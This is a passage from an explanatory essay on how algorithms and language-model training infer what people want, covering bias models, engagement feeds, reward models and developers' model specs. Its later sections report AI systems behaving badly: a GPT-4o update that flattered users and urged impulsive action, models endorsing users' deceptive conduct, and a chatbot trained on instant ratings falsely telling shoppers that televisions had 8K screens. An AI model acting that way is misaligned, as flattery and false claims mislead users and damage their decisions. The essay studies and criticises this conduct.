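Evans and colleagues' learner considers many possible people, who differ in their values, beliefs, biases and amount of random error, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed walk. When someone takes the short route and stops for a doughnut, the learner infers that they either choose very erratically or are a naive planner who prefers the café, but not by enough to keep walking. A detour is also ambiguous, because the person may have been avoiding temptation or heading for a noodle shop they didn't know was closed.

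In another test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three. A learner that did not account for the bias would infer that they preferred doughnuts, but Evans and colleagues' learner gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. That much uncertainty seems appropriate after only three trips.

The researchers also asked 120 people to explain the two routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People gave their highest ratings to giving in to temptation as the explanation for the short route, and to avoiding temptation as the explanation for the detour. The model therefore matches common sense, at least in this simple setting. But Armstrong and Mindermann would also expect this agreement if people share a normative assumption, so it doesn't show that the assumption is correct.

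This approach assumes that a meal's value to a person is what it is worth without discounting, and that the extra weight on a nearby doughnut is an error. The walks can't confirm this, because they would look the same if the smell of fresh doughnuts really made going in the best choice for the person. The learner can also find only the biases its designer included. Cindy Wyvell's rats pressed a lever harder when a light came on, not when sugar came closer. A learner that modelled only delay would have to treat those bursts as random error or as a change in what the rats valued.

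### Using one value to infer another

A person's other values can help a learner choose between explanations of their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the learner knows that Ben hates anchovies, the misread label is the better explanation.

De Font-Reaulx also gives a formula for how values depend on one another:

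V(o) = r(o) + the sum of impact(o, x) over everything else x that the person cares about

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, r(o) is its value in itself, and impact(o, x) is the expected value that o adds by making x more or less likely. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the flu vaccine cuts her risk from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 to her, even if it has no value in itself. If she were immune anyway, it would be worth nothing. Similarly, if a learner knows that the scroller wants to work well in the morning and believes that sleep helps, it could infer that they value sleep, even if they seldom go to bed on time.

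This approach makes good use of what a learner knows, but the learner needs a few values to start with. If it infers them from behaviour, it again needs an assumption about the planner. The method also works by finding reasons, and people value some things for no further reason. Someone may watch a clip purely because it is fun, so that all of the clip's value is in r(o). A craving needs no further reason either, so a swipe that serves no other purpose could come from pleasure or compulsion. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief, as with someone who smokes only because they think it is harmless.

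### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A learner can go wrong even if its designer wants to make people better off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a designer to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping the host will take it away.

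Their model applies this to an online platform. A user views one item after another, such as posts or videos, and has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W, the outside option, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
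- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next item before the reflective self can decide whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

A session has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that it would like to leave, but it has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The wait lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Therefore:

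average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the net utility would be positive. Suppose that v is 6 and W is 1 for two users:

| | p | q | Items while interested | Items after that | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
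| Second user | 8/9 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Second user, more moreish content | 0.92 | 0.5 | 2 | 11.5 | 13.5 | −1.5 |

The platform records sessions of ten items from both users, although the first gains twenty-five times as much as the second. If it makes the content slightly harder to stop consuming, the second user's sessions get longer, which looks like success. But once p passes about 0.91, a visit leaves that user worse off. At 0.92, sessions would average 13.5 items, but the user has stopped visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

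They prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. Moreish content isn't always bad, though, because the qualities that make it moreish can also make it more valuable. Suppose each item is worth 6 + 2p to the second user instead of 6. The user then gains most when p is 0.5, with sessions of three items and a net utility of 11, compared with 10 when p is 0. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.93, where sessions average nearly sixteen items and the user gains nothing.

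In this model, whether people come back is better evidence than how long they stay, because only the reflective self decides to visit. Real visits are less reliable, since a notification can trigger the impulse to open an app as well as to keep scrolling.

Kleinberg and colleagues also make an explicit normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones. Each item has a value for the impulsive self too, but they leave that value out of net utility. If the second user enjoyed the eight extra items, a hedonist would want to count that enjoyment.

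### What people say about their feeds

Surveys give some idea of how far real feeds depart from what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

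The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
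| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users preferred what the algorithm chose, though only by a tiny margin. This counts against the idea that engagement-based feeds mostly show people things they don't want. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so behaviour and stated preference agreed for tweets in general. They disagreed for political tweets, where users preferred the chronological selection. The audit took only a snapshot, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

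Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include.

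More recent evidence suggests that an algorithm can get the direction of a preference wrong. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X reported with the values expressed in posts. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, the survey covered 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

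The researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East that X's algorithm learns most from replies, and people tend to reply to posts that clash with their values. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with minus signs, since the algorithm treats an objection as a request for more. However, a clash of values doesn't prove that a post is unwelcome, since someone who values tolerance may want to see intolerant posts to argue with them.

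Platforms could ask users which values their feeds should reflect. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users give each value a weight. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. Epstein warns that ranking by people's stated values could produce feeds that merely echo their tastes.

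A small study of young adults suggests that this depends partly on the question. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts. Participants then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage more with those sources. In interviews, 20 participants built a news feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and contained about as wide a mix of political views as a feed ranked by engagement.

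The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had one. Their test for it was also loose, since it counted anyone who engaged with a kind of low-quality post and then gave that kind one coin or none, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. The result doesn't contradict Milli and colleagues' finding, because Kim and colleagues deliberately put a mix of views in the feeds. The tasks also differed. Milli and colleagues asked users what they wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues asked what a good feed for someone else should contain.

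Kim and colleagues treat stated preferences as a proxy for what people would choose after careful thought. That assumption is reasonable for an hour-long interview in which people explain their choices, but less so for quick answers about twenty tweets. A user who says no to an opponent's tweet may still believe, on reflection, that they ought to hear from the other side. A feed based on the quick answers would then be further from what the user endorses than the surveys suggest.

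### Blocking, unsubscribing and setting limits

Brown argues that nobody can infer second-order desires from the behaviour that recommender systems record. He imagines watching a flashy video for twelve seconds. He might have enjoyed it and want more, been drawn in by something he considers a waste of time, or watched it because he hated it. He might also not have watched it at all, because his spouse had started talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases. Brown takes this point from Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers can't work out people's preferences from their actions alone. In Brown's example, someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned treat or ashamed of having bought another pack.

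This is convincing for watching time, which Brown says barely counts as a decision. It is less convincing for behaviour in general, because people sometimes act to control their own later behaviour. Most participants in the *Digital Addiction* trial, for example, chose to limit their own apps. Brown cites this as evidence that people are failing to live by their second-order desires, so he too infers such desires from something people did. People give similar evidence when they take a detour round a doughnut shop, block an account that always draws them into arguments or unsubscribe from a shop's emails. If the smoker gives the rest of the pack to a friend and asks the friend not to return it, shame becomes a much better explanation than contentment.

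Blocking an account or setting a time limit doesn't prove that a person endorses using the app less. People sometimes block accounts because the posts are dull, or set limits because a partner complains. A limit might also come from a passing bout of guilt rather than a considered judgement. Treating a limit set at six o'clock as more authoritative than a swipe at midnight requires assuming that people judge better at a distance from temptation. Behaviour can show that a person is in conflict with themselves, and often what each side favours, but the designer has to decide which side the learner should serve.

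Deliberate actions are also rare. Brown cites research by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, who found that many users see no value in the controls platforms offer. A user who has never blocked anyone may be content or may not have found the button. A platform should therefore give a lot of weight to a block or limit, but shouldn't treat the absence of one as approval. Brown would prefer systems that ask users what they want, for example in conversation, and explain why they recommend each item.

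### What it costs to steer an algorithm

Users who know that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can also try to teach it. For example, someone who wants calm music while working might skip a favourite singer's songs because they are too distracting. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two selves. In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it.

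The algorithm wants to maximise engagement and can recommend item a, which holds people's attention longer, or item b, which this user finds more rewarding. Refusing a teaches the algorithm to offer b, but the user loses whatever reward a would have given. If other users' liking for a makes the algorithm hard to sway, refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead:

horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

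Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards to the user, and the horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations the user considers. If b is worth 10 and a is worth 5, the user has to look more than two recommendations ahead. The threshold rises to five if a is worth 8, and to ten if a is worth 9. Tempting items that are almost as good as the alternative are therefore the hardest to get rid of. Users with shorter horizons accept a every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending it.

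A button for signalling disinterest can reduce this burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose a is worth 8 and holds attention twice as long as b, and pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 1. Then the threshold falls from five recommendations to 3.5. The button helps because the user can signal what they want without giving up everything a offers. This advantage depends on people using the button.

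Shirali's model is theoretical, and assumes that users know their rewards and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Still, it suggests that steering is hardest for people who give little weight to the future, and that an algorithm that relies on their behaviour is especially likely to misread them. It also shows that a deliberate act isn't always a statement of taste. The person who skips a favourite singer at work may want to hear those songs that evening, but an algorithm that treated the skips as dislike would stop playing them altogether.

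## What preference-based training of language models captures

Chatbot developers can show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. This involves less guesswork than inferring why someone skipped a song, but the developer still records only which answer the person chose. The person may have preferred it because it was pleasant to read, because they expected it to help, or because they think an assistant ought to answer that way.

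### From comparisons to a score

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual way of fitting these scores assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b), which is the softmax rule with two options and β = 1. For example, an answer that scores 3 points higher than another wins 95 per cent of their comparisons. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, as a learner would for the shopper's tea and coffee. The reward model is a neural network that takes the text of an answer as input, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

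Comparisons determine only the differences between answers' scores. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability that either answer is preferred, so the scores lack the natural zero that pleasure has. If both answers would harm the person who asked, one is still labeled as preferred.

The scores also pool many people's judgements. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which one reward model learns from the comparisons of many crowdworkers. Suppose 100 people compare a soothing reply with a blunt one and 60 prefer the soothing reply. Its score would be higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The difference would be the same whether all 100 people were nearly indifferent, or 60 loved being soothed and 40 couldn't bear it. In both cases, a chatbot trained to maximise the score would learn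 to soothe everyone.

The people who compare replies are often not the ones who asked the question. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to experiments in 2017 that collected quick comparisons, mostly detached from any later use. A crowdworker comparing two replies to a stranger who wants to leave a job won't be affected by the result. They will probably favour the reply that reads better, seems more useful and fits their idea of good advice, or the idea in their instructions. The fitted r combines these criteria in unknown proportions.

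Lambert and colleagues treat a reward model as something to optimise against, not as an accurate representation of human values. They also note that a few economists think preferences are too hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. Standard preference-based training leaves these out. It can record that a user preferred the funnier reply, but not that the user wishes they cared less about being amused.

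### What each kind of feedback measures

A user's thumbs-up comes closest to liking, because people usually give it just after reading an answer, before they have experienced much beyond reading it. When the answer is advice, the rating also reflects the user's guess about how well the advice will turn out.

An expert who compares two replies about a medicine judges them against professional standards, which is closer to endorsement. But the endorsement is the expert's, and the patient may care more about staying alert at work than about the outcome the expert has in mind. Written principles also come closest to endorsement, in this case the developer's. In one method, a language model compares answers using the principles, and its verdicts replace human comparisons in the same formula.

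None of these signals isolates "wanting". How often people come back is a better clue, though they also come back to useful things.

| Signal | Closest to | Whose judgement or behaviour | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Liking | The user's, just after reading | Whether the answer was true or useful |
| Expert comparison | Endorsement | The expert's | What the user cares about |
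| Written principles | Endorsement | The developer's | Values the developer did not anticipate |
| Repeat use | "Wanting", mixed with habit and usefulness | The user's | Whether the user is glad to keep returning |

### When users' approval got more weight

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please the user. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

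OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal is added to the main signal with a weight of 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.6. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, so training favours flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

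OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't prove they were the main cause.

Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests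 look good. This resembles the example of Bob's diet in which approval has a veto, except that the approval is the company's.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments show that people can like sycophantic advice even when it affects how they treat others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done. The models did so about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

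The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. One used hypothetical conflicts, and in the other participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to sycophantic or non-sycophantic responses. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

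A further analysis found that the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be one reason for the effects. Cheng and colleagues found the effects across a broad range of participants and concluded that anyone could be susceptible. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, a model learned to single out the few users who would reward bad advice. If most people prefer an adviser who takes their side, a developer who trains on ratings will get a sycophantic model even if it doesn't learn to target particular users.

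The experiments measured participants' intentions, not whether they later apologised. Being less willing to make up is not always a mistake, since some people are right to end a relationship. But random assignment should have given both groups a similar mix of justified and unjustified grievances, so the difference between the groups came from the advice. A thumbs-up would have rewarded that advice, regardless of what participants might have thought of it after hearing the other side.

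The 50 per cent figure is for models available in 2025. The PRISM-X findings on flattery are more recent but use a different measure, so they can't show whether newer models endorse users' conduct less often.

### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

People who rate advice as soon as they get it are partly rating what they expect to happen, which the adviser can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating after showing a simulation of the consequences. They distinguish two quantities:

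foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given a separate model's prediction of what will happen

A chatbot can raise the first by making someone too optimistic, but this will not raise the second if the predicting model does not rely on what the chatbot said. Even if the prediction is inaccurate, the chatbot has no reason to exaggerate a product's merits, because exaggeration would not improve the predicted result of buying it.

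Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. Otherwise, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid £1,000 for an 8K television when another suitable one cost £800 would get 0.8.

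Another language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero, so shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. When it trained on ratings given in hindsight, both satisfaction and utility rose.

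The researchers then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after learning how the purchase had turned out.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
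| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who asked only for immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters when advice can be false and people soon find out that it was.

Rating advice in hindsight changes the target from how good the advice sounds to how well it turns out. Berridge and Aldridge describe two failures, and hindsight helps more with mistaken expectations than with choosing something that one correctly expects not to enjoy. The shoppers' requirements were fixed in advance, so the chatbot could mislead them about a television but could not change what they wanted from one. If it had persuaded them that 8K didn't matter, they might have been satisfied even in hindsight.

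The shopping training had only a small effect on sycophancy elsewhere. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.667 after hindsight training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages. A simulator can check a television's resolution much more easily than it can show the lawyer what ten years of painting would be like.

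### Asking again after real use

Researchers can also wait for real consequences instead of simulating them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ended. If a related email, such as a travel booking, later appeared, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked whether they would change their ratings.

Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 chatbot conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Reflection could also raise a rating. After reading several research papers, another participant decided that an earlier answer had been more relevant than it first seemed.

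These results are only suggestive. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed statistically significantly, and that change (p = 0.045) would not be significant after a standard correction for five tests. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework. Being asked to reflect may also have made people more critical, as one participant noticed in themselves.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the later ratings or claim that those ratings are the correct ones. A lower rating could reflect better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias. The later judgement is clearly better when the case involves a plainly false claim about a policy, but a designer would need a reason to prefer what a person thinks two days later about relationship advice.

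### Helping people work out what they prefer

A developer can also help people form a preference before recording it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a separate reward model for each person from a conversation:

1. The person sees a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains what is good or bad about each.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider.
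3. The person says whether those features matter, and can revise their earlier answers.
4. The system asks about the example it finds hardest to classify, and a language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new examples.

To find the hardest example, the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |P(acceptable) − P(unacceptable)|

If the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, so asking the person about the second example should be more useful.

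In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated farmer was behaving respectfully as it collected apples around its neighbours' orchards. The personal reward models had a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective conversation. Between them, the participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's answers did no better than chance, which shows that pooling answers can lose these differences between people.

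The second study asked nine participants whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. Accuracy was 65 per cent with the reflective conversation and 53 per cent without it. But participants agreed more about these dilemmas, and a simple neural network that pooled 30 answers from each participant reached 77 per cent. The conversation was therefore most useful when participants disagreed and the system had few examples from each.

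This method moves the target closer to endorsement, because people can correct the system's account of their reasons. However, the system may influence their answers. Several participants in the first study revised their idea of respect after reading its suggestions. Blair and colleagues collected the test answers after the conversation, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from opinions that the conversation had just helped create. That is a fault if the goal is to discover existing preferences, but less of one if people are glad of the help in forming them. All the participants came from one university, and the researchers did not use the resulting reward models to train a language model.

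Preferences can change after any such conversation, and people may forget what they said. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore tested prompting people while they scrolled through YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A browser extension suggested topics to see more of or avoid, and asked about videos in uncertain cases. It then steered the feed by simulating viewing behaviour and by adding and removing videos.

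In a ten-day trial, eight people used this version, which prompted them about their preferences, and seven used one that left them to set and update their preferences unprompted. The prompted group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the unprompted group. One person in the unprompted group forgot that the system existed. Videos on topics people had asked to see more of made up 49 per cent of the prompted group's feeds and 20 per cent of the unprompted group's. The groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw or in whether they felt their time was well spent.

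The prompts mostly led people to think about topics, and few participants wrote preferences about compulsive use or the pace of their feed. A system like this might therefore give the scroller better clips without helping them to stop at midnight. The study shows that frequent reflection can fit into casual browsing, but the designer still has to decide what to ask people to reflect on.

### What developers say they are aiming for

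Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, makes endorsement an explicit standard for reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Under the constitution, Claude should also care about users' long-term well-being and should not flatter them or try to maximise engagement. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because they benefit and not out of compulsion.

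The constitution's standard separates endorsement from wanting more clearly than a thumbs-up can. It also fits the finding by Kirk and colleagues that people can grow attached to a chatbot as its appeal fades. But it doesn't specify how informed or calm the person has to be when they reflect. This hardly matters in the code example, because any sensible kind of reflection would give the same answer. It matters more for a lonely person who talks to Claude every evening, values the company, and might or might not approve of the habit after a month of seeing friends instead. Claude would have to predict what that person would conclude from reflection they haven't done.

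OpenAI is more wary of acting on such predictions. Its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, has five main values in the October 2026 version. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. However, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

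*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), warns against models that optimise for immediate approval and against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. For example, if a person might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think. But it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

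This is a sensible way to use endorsement without letting a system impose it. A model could tell the lawyer what she might regret about leaving or staying, then help with whichever she chose. The approach would be less useful to someone whose instructions conflict, as the scroller's instructions at six in the evening and at midnight do, because treating instructions as the clearest signal doesn't determine which of them to follow.

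OpenAI's reason for relying on instructions resembles Russell's objection to putting values into machines. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the October revision, OpenAI argues that if its models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. The Spec still sets limits that users cannot remove, so the user's choice prevails by default but not always.

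KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. That seems harmless for answer length or bullet points, but it is riskier for warmth and agreement, because a user who likes being agreed with may experience flattery as a matter of style.

These documents state aims, and a model's behaviour can differ from them. KIberblick points out that OpenAI itself says its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The gap between aims and behaviour can be wide, as it was with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released when the Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. For Anthropic, the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and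 colleagues examined took place before it published the constitution, so they are not evidence of what difference the document made.

OpenAI has begun to test how well models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). These tests could catch a model that flatters people in violation of the Spec, but they would not show whether users were glad of the model's advice after acting on it.
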